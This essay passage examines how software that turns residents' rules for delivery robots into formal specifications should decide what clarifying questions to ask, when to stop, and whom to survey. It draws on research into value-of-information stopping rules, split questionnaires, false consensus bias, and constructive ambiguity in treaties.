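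In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) build the difficulties into their simulated users, who misstate what they want, run out of patience and change their minds without saying so. Asking still helped in most cases. On shop-service tasks, an agent that never asked succeeded 49.9% of the time, and the best agent that asked succeeded 71.6% of the time. On a product-search task, the gain was only from 52.5% to 58.0%, and one published method of asking did worse than not asking, at 45.6%. The researchers wrote the rules for these users' behaviour, but the problem also occurs with real users. Among conversations on a commercial agent platform for which two automated judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user meant and the information the agent had.

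The discouraging findings are the most likely to hold for real respondents. If a model drops a requirement that a simulated user stated perfectly, it is unlikely to do better with a hesitant resident's answer. An agent that fails to notice a gap never asks about it, so the quality of the user's answers makes no difference. The gains are less likely to hold, especially those in the Lean study, where the answers came from someone who had read the solution. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) offers some encouragement, as questioning skills learned from simulated users carried over to 76 real people, though the task was describing pictures.

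Respondents also make mistakes, and the three ways of using an answer handle these differently. Suppose a resident forbids the beeping at five minutes on Monday and, having forgotten, allows it on Thursday. Software that discards candidates deletes the short-silence reading on Monday and the other three on Thursday, leaving none. A model that rewrites the sentence may hide the contradiction behind a phrase such as "should normally stay off", which no later reader would recognise as two opposite answers. If the software keeps both answers as tests, no formula can pass both, and the software can show the resident the case with the two answers and ask which one to keep.

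## When to stop asking, and whom to ask

Software that asks clarifying questions needs a rule for when to stop, because a resident who clicks "yes" to everything after the sixth question can do more damage than one who gives up. In a town with thousands of residents, it also matters who gets which question.

### Three stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of questions, such as the three or ten allowed in the experiment with Lean specifications. This protects the respondent's time, but it doesn't prioritise questions about a robot's brakes over questions about the colour of its flag.

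Software with a confidence threshold asks questions until its confidence reaches a set level. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses a threshold to decide whether a request to a chatbot needs a question at all. Several language models answer the request, and a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy, the measure of uncertainty written H in the red button example. An entropy of 0.45 or more counts as a sign that the request is unclear, and a four-to-one split among the answers is enough to reach it. Another model judges the request itself, and if the two signals conflict, a further model decides. The threshold is the same for every subject, even though 95% confidence is plenty for the colour of the flag and far too little for the braking distance.

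The software can also compare what an answer is worth with what it costs to get. The value of information of a question is the expected improvement in the final decision that the answer brings, before subtracting the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it for a question q in this way:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(y) − V₀

V₀ is the expected result of the best decision the software could make now. V(y) is the expected result of the best decision after answer y, and P(y) is the probability of that answer. If each question carries a penalty of c, the software asks the one with the highest VoI(q) − c and stops when VoI(q) − c is not positive for any question.

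### What an answer is worth

Suppose the residents' list contains the demand "Robots must go silent outside the hospital", and the software has found four readings:

- The robot must stop playing its jingle (0.4).
- It must stop the jingle and its spoken announcements (0.3).
- It must make no sound at all, so it has to switch off its motor too (0.2).
- It must switch off its radio, because the signal could disturb medical equipment (0.1).

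A formula that doesn't match what the residents meant carries a penalty of 1 unit, for the annoyance and the work of correcting it. But if the robots keep transmitting when the residents meant the radio, a patient's heart monitor may fail, and the penalty is 100.

If the software adopts the jingle formula without asking, the expected loss is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.5. The announcements and motor formulas do slightly worse. The radio formula costs 1 if the residents meant any of the other readings, so its expected loss is only 0.9. The best formula to adopt without asking is therefore the one that is least likely to be right. (Switching off everything at once would match none of the readings, so it would cost 1 for certain.)

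| Question | Readings that imply "yes" | Information gain | Expected loss afterwards | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the robot still talk to people there? | Jingle; radio | 1.00 bits | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Is the jingle the only thing that must stop? | Jingle | 0.97 bits | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| May the robot still use its radio there? | All except radio | 0.47 bits | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the answer to the radio question is "no", the software adopts the radio formula and loses nothing. If the answer is "yes", the software adopts the jingle formula, which is wrong if the residents meant the announcements (0.3) or the motor (0.2). The expected loss falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the question is worth 0.4. The jingle question is worth the same, although it provides twice as much information. The question about talking provides the most information and is worth the least, because a "yes" doesn't establish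 whether the software can safely leave the radio on.

If the penalty for asking a question is more than 0.4 and the software can ask only once, it should adopt the radio formula without asking. If it can ask several questions, judging them one at a time can make it stop too soon. Suppose the penalty is 0.45 per question. No single question reduces the expected loss by that much, so the software would ask nothing. But it could ask about the jingle, then if necessary the announcements, and then if necessary the radio. This always finds the right reading and takes 1.9 questions on average, for an average total penalty of 0.855, slightly less than the expected loss of 0.9 from not asking.

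The value of a question, like information gain, falls when people answer wrongly. If respondents get the radio question wrong one time in ten, a "yes" still leaves a 1.2% chance that the radio must be off. At a cost of 100, that risk alone is worse than adopting the radio formula, so the software adopts it whatever they answer, and the question has no value. Asking helps only if respondents are wrong less than about 4% of the time. The hospital's technicians may be that reliable, but a passer-by probably isn't.

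The software cannot ask about a reading that is missing from the list, whichever stopping rule it uses. If none of the translations had produced the radio reading, the software would have put the expected loss of the jingle formula at 0.56 instead of 10.5.

### Thresholds that follow from costs

A fixed confidence threshold can give the right decision. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats it as a special case of the expected-value calculation. It is guaranteed to give the best decision only if the benefit of acting rises steadily with the probability being compared to the threshold and everything else stays the same.

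The system in *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and each combination of instruction type and response has a penalty. Derner derives the thresholds for these decisions from the penalties for mistakes.

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
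| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or ambiguous. Carrying it out has an expected cost of 5(1 − p) and asking has an expected cost of p, so the robot should ask unless p is above 5/6 (83%). If the instruction is either clear or unsafe, carrying it out has an expected cost of 20(1 − p) and asking has an expected cost of p + 2(1 − p), which raises the threshold to 18/19 (95%). An operator can adjust these thresholds by changing the costs, without any retraining. For example, doubling the cost of every question lowers the first threshold from 83% to 71%.

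The table also shows that even a unanimous vote can be too weak to justify acting. Suppose a model classifies an instruction as "clear" ten times out of ten. A standard correction for small samples still gives each of the other three conditions a probability of about 4%. Carrying out the instruction then has an expected loss of 1.17, compared with 1.00 for asking, so the robot asks. For two of the six model set-ups that Derner tested, a version that relied on the vote alone never carried out a clear instruction. CATWAY avoids this by combining the vote with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is.

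Derner fitted the system to household instructions and then tested it with three small models. The system had a lower average cost than simpler methods, including a prompt that told the model the costs, in all 18 household comparisons. With two new kinds of robot, it was significantly better in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly worse. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. The tests used written scenes rather than moving robots, and Derner chose the range of designs to compare after seeing test results, so the system may do somewhat worse elsewhere.

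As Derner acknowledges, the numbers in the cost table reflect a preference, not measurements. The town has to decide for itself how many unnecessary questions it would accept to prevent one injury.

### The rules in competition

Dong and colleagues compared all three rules. In one test, a model earned 1 point for guessing an animal or 10 for diagnosing a disease, minus a penalty for each question it asked. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers tried nine settings for the rival rules and kept the best one at each penalty level.

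| Cost of a question | Best rival | Rival's score | Score with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

Value of information needed no adjustment, and across all the tests it matched or beat the best rival method in 18 of 20 conditions. The best rival changes as the penalty for each question rises, so anyone who uses a budget or a threshold has to keep adjusting it. But at the highest penalty, value of information did worse than asking nothing. With accurate probabilities, that shouldn't happen on average, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

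*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in an assistant called REVOIR. It generates several guesses about what the user wants, predicts how the user would answer a question under each guess, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. In one test, it prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of users whose profiles appeared as examples in its prompt, and 56% for new users. A model trained to ask questions in this kitchen satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

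That comparison involves two quite different systems. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made a closer one using ambiguous factual questions. They gave REVOIR's machinery two other goals, either to ask until the entropy fell below a threshold or to gain as much information as possible. With GPT-5.4-mini, both versions answered about as accurately as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With ordinary prompting, the models asked too few questions, and even fewer when they had more time to reason.

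REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct its answer afterwards, because a correction provides information too. This would be sensible for the jingle, since the robots can play it for a day and wait for complaints. The residents wouldn't want to learn about the radio that way, so the harm attributed to a mistake has to include whatever happens before somebody corrects it.

These tests used language models in place of human users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too early, as described for the hospital.

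### When people ask and when they stop answering

People weigh similar considerations when they decide whether to ask. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) had 125 people choose replies in situations such as a bartender being asked "What drinks do you have?" If the bar had eight drinks and the customer's taste was uncertain, participants often asked what kind of drink the customer wanted. If it had only four, they tended to list them all. The paper explains these choices by expected regret, which is how much a person can expect to lose by acting now rather than with full information. Expected regret equals the value of a perfect answer, 0.9 in the hospital example, which is the most any question can be worth.

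In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they would be to ask before following an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was more than one cabinet, but were no higher with three cabinets than with two. Raising the stakes, for instance from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. The situations were imagined, but software that learned when to ask by copying people might give too little weight to the stakes.

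A respondent can also end the conversation. M R and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. In each session, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image, and answered as many of an assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The median number answered was three. The researchers compared an ordinary model with a version they had trained to recover as many missing details as possible.

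| | Ordinary model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per session | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Length of a session | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Words read and written in the conversation | 195 | 267 |

The images also matched the photographs better with the trained model. Its questions were longer and drew longer answers, so participants exchanged more words in less time. The advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions, but the researchers found no advantage when people answered at most one question.

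If residents also leave after about three questions, the software has to ask the most valuable ones first, whatever its stopping rule. The participants had an easier task than the residents, because they could look at the photograph whenever they needed an answer. The software also shouldn't leave the decision to stop to the assistant. In simulations, the trained models stopped too early when they could end the questioning, and they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details.

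### Dividing the questions among the residents

Suppose 40 questions are worth asking and the town has 10,000 residents. If every resident answers every question, the town collects 400,000 answers, which take about 3,300 hours at half a minute each. It could instead put each question to 400 residents chosen at random. That would take 16,000 answers, an average of 1.6 per resident, and about 133 hours.

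The smaller number makes the result less exact. If a share p of the town would say yes, then 95% of random samples of n people will give a share within this distance of p:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The distance is greatest when opinion is evenly divided. For p = 0.5 and n = 400, it is 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. Halving the distance would take four times as many people.

Often the town doesn't need to halve the margin of error. If 88% of the sample say that a robot may sound its alarm when its brakes fail, asking the other 9,600 residents is very unlikely to reverse the verdict. If 52% say so, the town can ask more people, but it may only get a more precise measure of the split, and it would then need a way to handle divided answers. A first sample of 100 people, with a margin of about 10 points, is enough to identify the questions on which most people agree.

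In what survey researchers call a split questionnaire, each person answers only some of the questions. *Using Genetic Algorithms in a Large Nationally Representative American Sample* describes one in which 7,884 Americans each received 60 questions chosen at random from a much longer list. Every question still got at least 1,655 answers.

If the town chooses each resident's questions entirely at random, it may miss verdicts that fit none of the readings, as in the red button example, because these show up only if the same resident answered both questions. Related cases should therefore stay together. GESIS's *Split Questionnaire Designs as a clever way to make surveys shorter* (2025) explains that how researchers group questions affects the quality of the estimates. The town could also ask everyone a few essential questions. *Psychosocial Burden and Supportive Care Needs of Informal Caregivers*,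 a plan for a study of people who look after dying relatives, puts 14 items in every follow-up questionnaire and divides the rest at random into six blocks.

### What long questionnaires do to the answers

The figure of 1.6 answers per resident holds only if everyone replies. *Factors Influencing Response Rates in National Internet-Based Questionnaires* (Birkeland, Haakonsson and Möller, 2026) describes a survey that reached 22,288 Danish men through the official digital mailbox, and only 30% completed it. At that rate, the town would get replies from 3,000 people even if it invited everyone, and each would have to answer five or six questions, which is still far fewer than 40.

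Long questionnaires deter some people from starting. Of the men who received the shortest Danish version, 33% completed it, compared with 27% for the longest, which had more than twice as many words. Some of that difference may come from other features of the longer versions, such as more distressing content. The Cochrane review *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* combines 72 trials with 84,954 participants and found that a shorter postal questionnaire raised the odds of a reply by 58%, though the effect varied widely between trials.

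Once people have started, a few extra questions seem to matter less. *Impact of Length or Relevance of Questionnaires on Attrition in Online Trials* found that giving participants 23 or 34 additional questions instead of 10 lowered the share who completed the follow-up by no more than about 2%. But these participants had already joined a trial, so they were probably more committed than a resident who opens a message from the town hall. Much longer questionnaires lose people even after they have started. In *Implications for Electronic Surveys in Inpatient Settings*, 15% to 20% of hospital patients dropped out during the first 100 questions.

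The difficulty of questions may matter more than their number. *Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation* describes an experiment in which adding 12 questions to an easy survey made no significant difference, but adding 12 harder questions to an already difficult survey made another 6% of people abandon it. This is another reason to ask people to judge concrete cases rather than give them lists of paraphrases.

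Respondents who finish a survey can be a bigger problem than those who quit. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) is about respondents who answer accurately at first, then become careless after a certain question and stay that way until the end. According to *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, careless respondents may give the same answer to every question or answer at random. Random answers pull the result towards 50% but rarely turn a minority into a majority, whereas identical answers can. If 48% of careful respondents would allow something and one respondent in ten clicks "yes" throughout, the result will be 53%.

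Peytchev and Peytcheva (2017), in *Reduction of measurement error due to survey length*, tested experimentally whether splitting a questionnaire reduces error. Answers contained more error when the same questions came late in the survey, and the split version kept the error lower. Splitting requires statistical estimates for the questions each person skipped, but the uncertainty this added did not cancel the benefit. The town's task is even simpler because it needs the share of residents who would allow each case, so it doesn't have to estimate what any particular resident would have said about the other 35.

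### Where a random sample is not enough

A random sample can miss the people a rule affects most. If ten residents have guide dogs, a sample of 400 leaves out all ten about two times in three. When it includes one, that person's answer counts for a quarter of a percentage point. The town should ask all ten how robots should behave near guide dogs, and look at their answers separately.

The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. In the Danish survey, 42% of the oldest men took part but only 23% of the youngest. The town knows how many residents of each age it has, so it can correct for age by giving more weight to groups that reply less often. It can't easily do this for experiences that no register records. Suppose robots have hit 10% of the residents, and that all of these residents and 30% of the others want a lower speed limit. The true share in favour is 37%. If 60% of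 those who were hit reply to the survey and only 30% of the others do, the result will be 43%. Inviting more people doesn't reduce this error. Reminders may reduce it if they persuade people with less interest in the subject to reply. In the first wave of the Danish survey, a reminder after two weeks raised participation from 21% to 31%.

Some questions concern one person's rights, and nobody else can answer them. If 95% of a sample would let robots film their front gardens, it may be worth offering residents the choice, but the town still doesn't know whether the family at number 12 agrees, and their neighbours' opinion can't replace their consent. The software has to ask every household on the route, and the formula has to treat no reply as a refusal.

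## Disagreements that a clear question brings out

Suppose 1,000 residents all support the sentence "The robots must not endanger anyone." The software then describes a robot that drives up behind a woman at full speed and brakes at the last moment. Its brakes are reliable, so it was never going to hit her, but she gets a bad fright. When the software asks whether the robot endangered her, 600 residents say no and 400 say yes.

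Everyone has given a clear answer, so another question about what they meant won't help. The residents agreed only on the words, and the two groups need different formulas:

G ∀r ∀p ¬Injures(r,p)

G ∀r ∀p (¬Injures(r,p) ∧ ¬Frightens(r,p))

The injury formula permits late braking and the fright formula forbids it. (Both predicates need grounding, as "harm" did. "Frightens" might become a limit on how fast a robot may approach someone from behind.)

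### Why the residents thought they agreed

People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, a tendency psychologists call false consensus bias. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) tested whether this bias extends to the meaning of words. They chose two insurance policy terms that American courts had interpreted differently. In one story, workers fall ill after breathing contaminated sand, and the question is whether "pollution" caused the damage. In the other, a ski lodge blasts rock and the tremors crack a neighbour's house, and the question is whether "earth movement" caused the damage.

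The researchers asked 120 people queuing at a refreshment stand in a park and 64 judges at a conference about one story each. Participants answered yes, no or "can't decide", then estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. The table shows the judges' estimates for other judges.

| Participants and term | Said yes | Agreement they expected | Said no | Agreement they expected |
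|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park visitors, "pollution" | 45.0% | 60.5% | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Park visitors, "earth movement" | 40% | 67.4% | 40% | 63.1% |
| Judges, "pollution" | 12.1% | 69.5% | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Judges, "earth movement" | 22.6% | 71% | 71.0% | 72.5% |

Neither side had a majority among the park visitors, though both expected a comfortable one. The visitors' answers hardly changed when "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay instead of being excused, so they weren't simply siding against insurance companies. The judges agreed with one another more often, but those in the minority didn't know it. Only four judges said the sand was pollution, so their average is weak evidence by itself, though it fits the pattern.

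Two insurance terms are a narrow basis for a general claim. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 25 terms and 1,380 recruits in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*. In one of their cases, a policy covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and a gale drives lake waves into a house. In the cases the researchers considered debatable, participants overestimated agreement by 15.3 percentage points on average. The size of the error varied a lot between cases, and participants sometimes slightly underestimated agreement where nearly everybody agreed.

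The researchers misjudged their readers too. They had written some cases in which they thought the policy plainly did not apply, but only 72% of participants said so. Waldon and colleagues remark that they probably showed some false consensus bias of their own. Engineers who draft the residents' questions could make the same mistake, and decide that a word is too clear to ask about. Nor could they have relied on the language model in that study to predict where people would disagree. It did so poorly without examples from the survey, and better but still unreliably with them. (Newer models may do better.)

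The bias extends to ordinary nouns. Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person saw 36 pairs twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't guessing. But two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Participants expected about two thirds of the others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

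Marti and colleagues grouped people with similar answers and found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept in their sample, and between 9 and 19 of each politician concept. They got similar numbers when another 1,000 people judged whether particular adjectives fitted. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. People can disagree about whether a finch resembles a whale and still call the same birds finches, so these results don't measure how often people disagree about "endanger". They do suggest that people would be slow to notice such a disagreement.

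Agreement usually breaks down on unusual cases. Solan and colleagues illustrate this with an older experiment on the word "lie". All 67 participants said a man lied when he had eaten a cake and denied it. When another man called in sick to go to a match and then turned out to have food poisoning, 57% said he had lied, 31% said he hadn't, and the rest couldn't decide. Most of the residents probably pictured a robot knocking somebody down when they signed their sentence, and they do agree about that case. If they are like the people in these studies, the 400 believe they outnumber the 600.

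### Leaving the wording open on purpose

The residents didn't know that their sentence hid a disagreement, but negotiators sometimes leave wording open deliberately so that parties who disagree can all accept it. This is called constructive ambiguity, a term usually credited to the American diplomat Henry Kissinger.

The standard example is Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in November 1967, after the Six-Day War. Alongside an end to all claims of belligerency, it calls for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories". Let Taken(t) mean that Israel occupied territory t in that war, and Left(t) that its forces have left it. The phrase can then mean either of these:

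∀t (Taken(t) → F Left(t))

∃t (Taken(t) ∧ F Left(t))

The "all" formula requires Israel to leave every territory it took, while the "some" formula would be satisfied if it left only Sinai. The British ambassador, who sponsored the resolution, told the Council that the words were "perfectly clear". Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State at the time, later said that the Americans had wanted the phrase "left a little vague" so that negotiators could straighten out the border, but had never contemplated Israel keeping much land. That is a third reading, between the two formulas. Rusk also thought that the French version, which is equally authentic, said "the territories".

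The parties to Resolution 242 agreed on general words and left the particulars for later. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the opposite approach in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). In an incompletely theorized agreement, people agree on the outcome of a particular case and on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

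The difference matters for the town, because an incompletely theorized agreement does not prevent a proof. Suppose all 1,000 residents would forbid a robot to sound its horn right behind somebody at the kerb. The 400 object because the horn would frighten the person, and the 600 because the person might jump into the traffic. The formula only has to forbid the horn, so nobody needs to settle which reason is right. Questions about concrete cases therefore bring out the kind of agreement Sunstein describes as well as hidden disagreements.

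There is a good case for constructive ambiguity in the residents' sentence. All 1,000 residents support it, whereas either formula would lose a large share of them. Adopting it lets them move on to rules that nobody disputes, such as those for brakes and crossings. The residents also have little experience of robots. After six months, they may have stopped noticing late braking or come to hate it, and a choice made then would be better informed. The ambiguity also spares the 400 from reading a by-law under which their fear doesn't count. Sunstein, too, regards agreement without shared principles as a way for people to show each other respect, although he is writing about agreement on particulars.

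But a dispute left unsettled will probably come back at a worse time, after the operator has bought two hundred robots that brake late and someone has fallen. Until then, whoever interprets the sentence gains power. Solan and colleagues describe how this happens in insurance. Insurers know from earlier lawsuits which events people argue about, so they can write broad exclusions that a customer will read narrowly. A company that runs robots in thirty towns has the same advantage over residents who are thinking about the word "endanger" for the first time.

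It is hard to establish how such agreements turn out. Resolution 242 became the basis for Israel's peace treaties with Egypt in 1979 and Jordan in 1994, yet lawyers still disagree about how much withdrawal it requires. Many international agreements on natural resources are also ambiguous, as Fischhendler (2008) points out in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*. In *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, Fischhendler (2008) found no empirical study of whether constructive ambiguity can do damage, and examined the question using the water agreement between Israel and Jordan. The article concentrates on the years after signing, when the ambiguous wording had already helped to close the deal and officials had to divide the water.

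Clearer agreements seem to do better in civil wars. *Intrastate peace agreements and the durability of peace* (2013) used data on periods of peace between 1946 and 2010 and found that peace lasted longer where the agreement was well designed. Agreements that carefully addressed every obstacle to cooperation had the strongest effect. But the study measures the quality of the whole design, not just the clarity of the wording, and enemies who already trust each other a little may find it easier to write a careful text. Foday-Musa (2025) looks directly at vagueness in the failed 1996 Abidjan accord between the two sides in Sierra Leone's civil war. Critics blame the accord's unclear provisions for some of the trouble in carrying it out. But a single failure can't show whether the parties would have signed anything clearer, and nobody can count the wars that continued because negotiators insisted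 on precise language.

### Five ways to handle the split

Verification can't begin until someone defines "endanger", whereas diplomats can leave the meaning of "territories" unsettled for decades. If the residents don't decide whether late braking counts as a violation, whoever writes the formula will decide for them.

The town should first check whether the two groups want different things. The software asked about the word "endanger", and some of the 600 may think that a fright isn't a danger but still want robots to stop frightening people. If most of them do, the town can ban late braking explicitly, without settling what "endanger" means. Suppose, though, that the 600 would allow late braking because it speeds up deliveries, and the 400 would forbid it.

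A second situation helps to compare the options. A robot's brakes fail on a hill and it rolls towards a man who has his back to it. The robot will hit him unless it sounds its horn, which will make him leap aside in terror.

| Option | Late braking | Horn or silence on the hill |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce both readings | Forbidden | Both forbidden |
| Adopt the majority's reading | Allowed | Horn allowed, silence forbidden |
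| Keep a distribution over the two formulas | Allowed as often as the threshold permits | Horn breaks one formula, silence breaks both |
| Vary the rule by place or person | Forbidden only where the fright formula applies | Horn allowed, except where the fright formula applies |
| Leave "endanger" to a public board | Depends on the board's definition | Depends on the board's definition |

Since the fright formula includes the injury formula, enforcing both readings means enforcing the fright formula. For late braking, the only drawback for the 600 is some lost speed. On the hill, it leaves the robot with no permitted action. The same can happen without an emergency, because somebody terrified of robots may be frightened whether the robot drives on, turns round or stands still. Engineers can use a solver to search the world model in advance for situations where no action is permitted.

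Because all 1,000 residents agree that injuries count, the town can escape most dead ends by giving injuries priority:

G ∀r ∀p (¬Injures(r,p) ∧ (Frightens(r,p) → Unavoidable(r)))

Unavoidable(r) means that every other action open to robot r would also frighten or injure somebody. The robot on the hill may now sound its horn, but late braking is still forbidden because the robot could have slowed down earlier. The 400 might well accept this version if asked. However, it also excuses a robot that has needlessly put itself in a situation where every action would frighten or injure somebody.

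The simplest option is to adopt the majority's reading. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, recommend something like this for contracts. They would ask a large representative sample what the disputed wording means and adopt the meaning that most people support. *Interpreting a Contract*, by Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, adds that the majority must be clear, or the term counts as ambiguous. Whether 60% is clear enough is debatable. If it isn't, the town could borrow a principle from American insurance law, which interprets ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it. If the operator drafted the residents' sentence, the town would then adopt the reading of the 400.

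A majority vote also doesn't account for how much each person has at stake. The 600 get their parcels a few minutes sooner, while some of the 400 may stop walking to the shops.

The definition of guaranteed safety from Dalrymple and colleagues allows a probability distribution over several specifications, so the town could give the injury formula a weight of 0.6 and the fright formula 0.4. These weights are the shares of the population that meant each formula. Everyone's meaning is already clear, so no further question will move the 0.4 towards 0 or 1. The probabilities in the hospital example instead measured the software's uncertainty about the one thing the residents meant.

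Using the weights to average the two results is the obvious approach, but it can go badly wrong. Suppose a fleet passes if its average over a month is at least 0.9, though a real threshold would be much higher. One fleet never injures anybody but has a 30% chance of frightening someone, so it satisfies the injury formula with probability 1 and the fright formula with probability 0.7. Another fleet has a 10% chance of hitting someone and frightens only the people it hits.

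Fleet that frightens: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

Fleet that injures: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.90

The fleet that injures people passes and the other one fails, although almost every resident would presumably prefer the one that fails. The average gives this result because the fright formula treats a fright and a broken leg as equally bad. The town could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each formula, demanding 0.99999 for injuries and 0.9 for frights, which would give the 400 some protection and the 600 some speed. But the vote doesn't determine either number, so the residents would also have to agree on both.

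Letting the rule vary by place works well if the two groups live apart. Suppose 300 of the old town's 400 residents want the fright formula, but only 100 of the 600 residents in the rest of the town do. If each area follows its own majority, 800 people live under the rule they prefer, compared with 600 under a single rule for the whole town. If both areas were split 60 to 40 in the same direction, local rules would gain nothing.

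Varying the rule by person sounds fairer still. Residents who want more space could register, and robots would slow down early for them. But the robots would need a way to recognise those residents, which not everyone will like, and the town would need a default for visitors and small children. If the 400 are spread evenly through the town and a robot approaches five residents at random, the chance that at least one is registered is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. On a busy pavement, the robots would therefore have to follow the fright formula nearly all the time.

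The remaining option keeps the open word in the by-law and gives somebody the job of defining it:

G ∀r ∀p ¬Endangers(r,p)

A public board decides what Endangers(r,p) means in the world model's variables and publishes the definition with its reasons. All 1,000 residents can go on supporting the sentence, while the verifier gets a definite formula. The board must still choose between the 600 and the 400, which leaves the decision to a few people. But the residents know who those people are and can challenge or replace them, which they can't do with an engineer who settled the matter in a line of code. The robots have no usable rule until the board publishes its definition, so the town needs a temporary one. The version that gives priority to injuries would be a cautious choice.

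### Who sees the split, and who can bend it

If nobody publishes the survey result, both groups will go on thinking they are the majority, and the losing group will suspect a trick. A general warning about false consensus won't correct this. Solan and colleagues describe an experiment in which students learned about the bias beforehand and showed it anyway. The residents need to see the actual count after they have answered, so that it can't sway their answers, but before the town chooses a formula.

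The operator should not see the count before the residents do. If only the company knows how the town is divided, it can propose wording that sounds strict to the 400 but permits whatever the 600 would allow. Solan and colleagues suggest that insurers who use a term in an unusually broad sense should have to make this obvious, perhaps with examples. The town could likewise print the story of the woman and the late-braking robot next to the rule, with the formula's verdict. The certificate that comes with the proof should also state which reading was proved. "Proved not to endanger anyone" would mislead 400 people if the engineers had proved the injury formula.

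A count of 600 to 400 can be an artefact of the survey. Suppose half of the residents get the question about the woman first, and 350 of those 500 say that she was not in danger. The other half first read about a child who panicked and ran from a robot, and only 250 of them say so. The total is 600, but the 60% majority is not stable, because the share is 70% in one order and 50% in the other. If every resident had received the questions in the same order, the survey would not have revealed this difference. Struchiner and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments, where adding a question about blame changed how people judged whether somebody had broken a rule. Ben-Shahar and colleagues recommend varying the prompts at random so that researchers can check whether different phrasing would have changed the result.

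A survey's wording can hide a disagreement as well as create one. Nearly everyone would agree that "robots should not frighten people unnecessarily", because the 600 can consider late braking necessary for fast delivery while the 400 can consider it unnecessary. The survey would then report a consensus that is no more informative than the original sentence. Leaving out the option "can't decide" also distorts the results, because the 13% to 20% of park visitors who chose it would have had to pick a side.

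The choice of case probably matters most. If the robot stops three metres behind the woman, perhaps 900 residents will say she was in no danger, and if it stops a hand's breadth away, perhaps only 200 will. Whoever chooses the distance can therefore determine which view gets a majority, so the software should ask about several distances. If most residents change their verdict somewhere between a hand's breadth and three metres, the town mainly disagrees about how close is too close, and it can negotiate a distance. If 400 people object at every distance at which the robot can startle someone, the disagreement is about whether fear counts at all.
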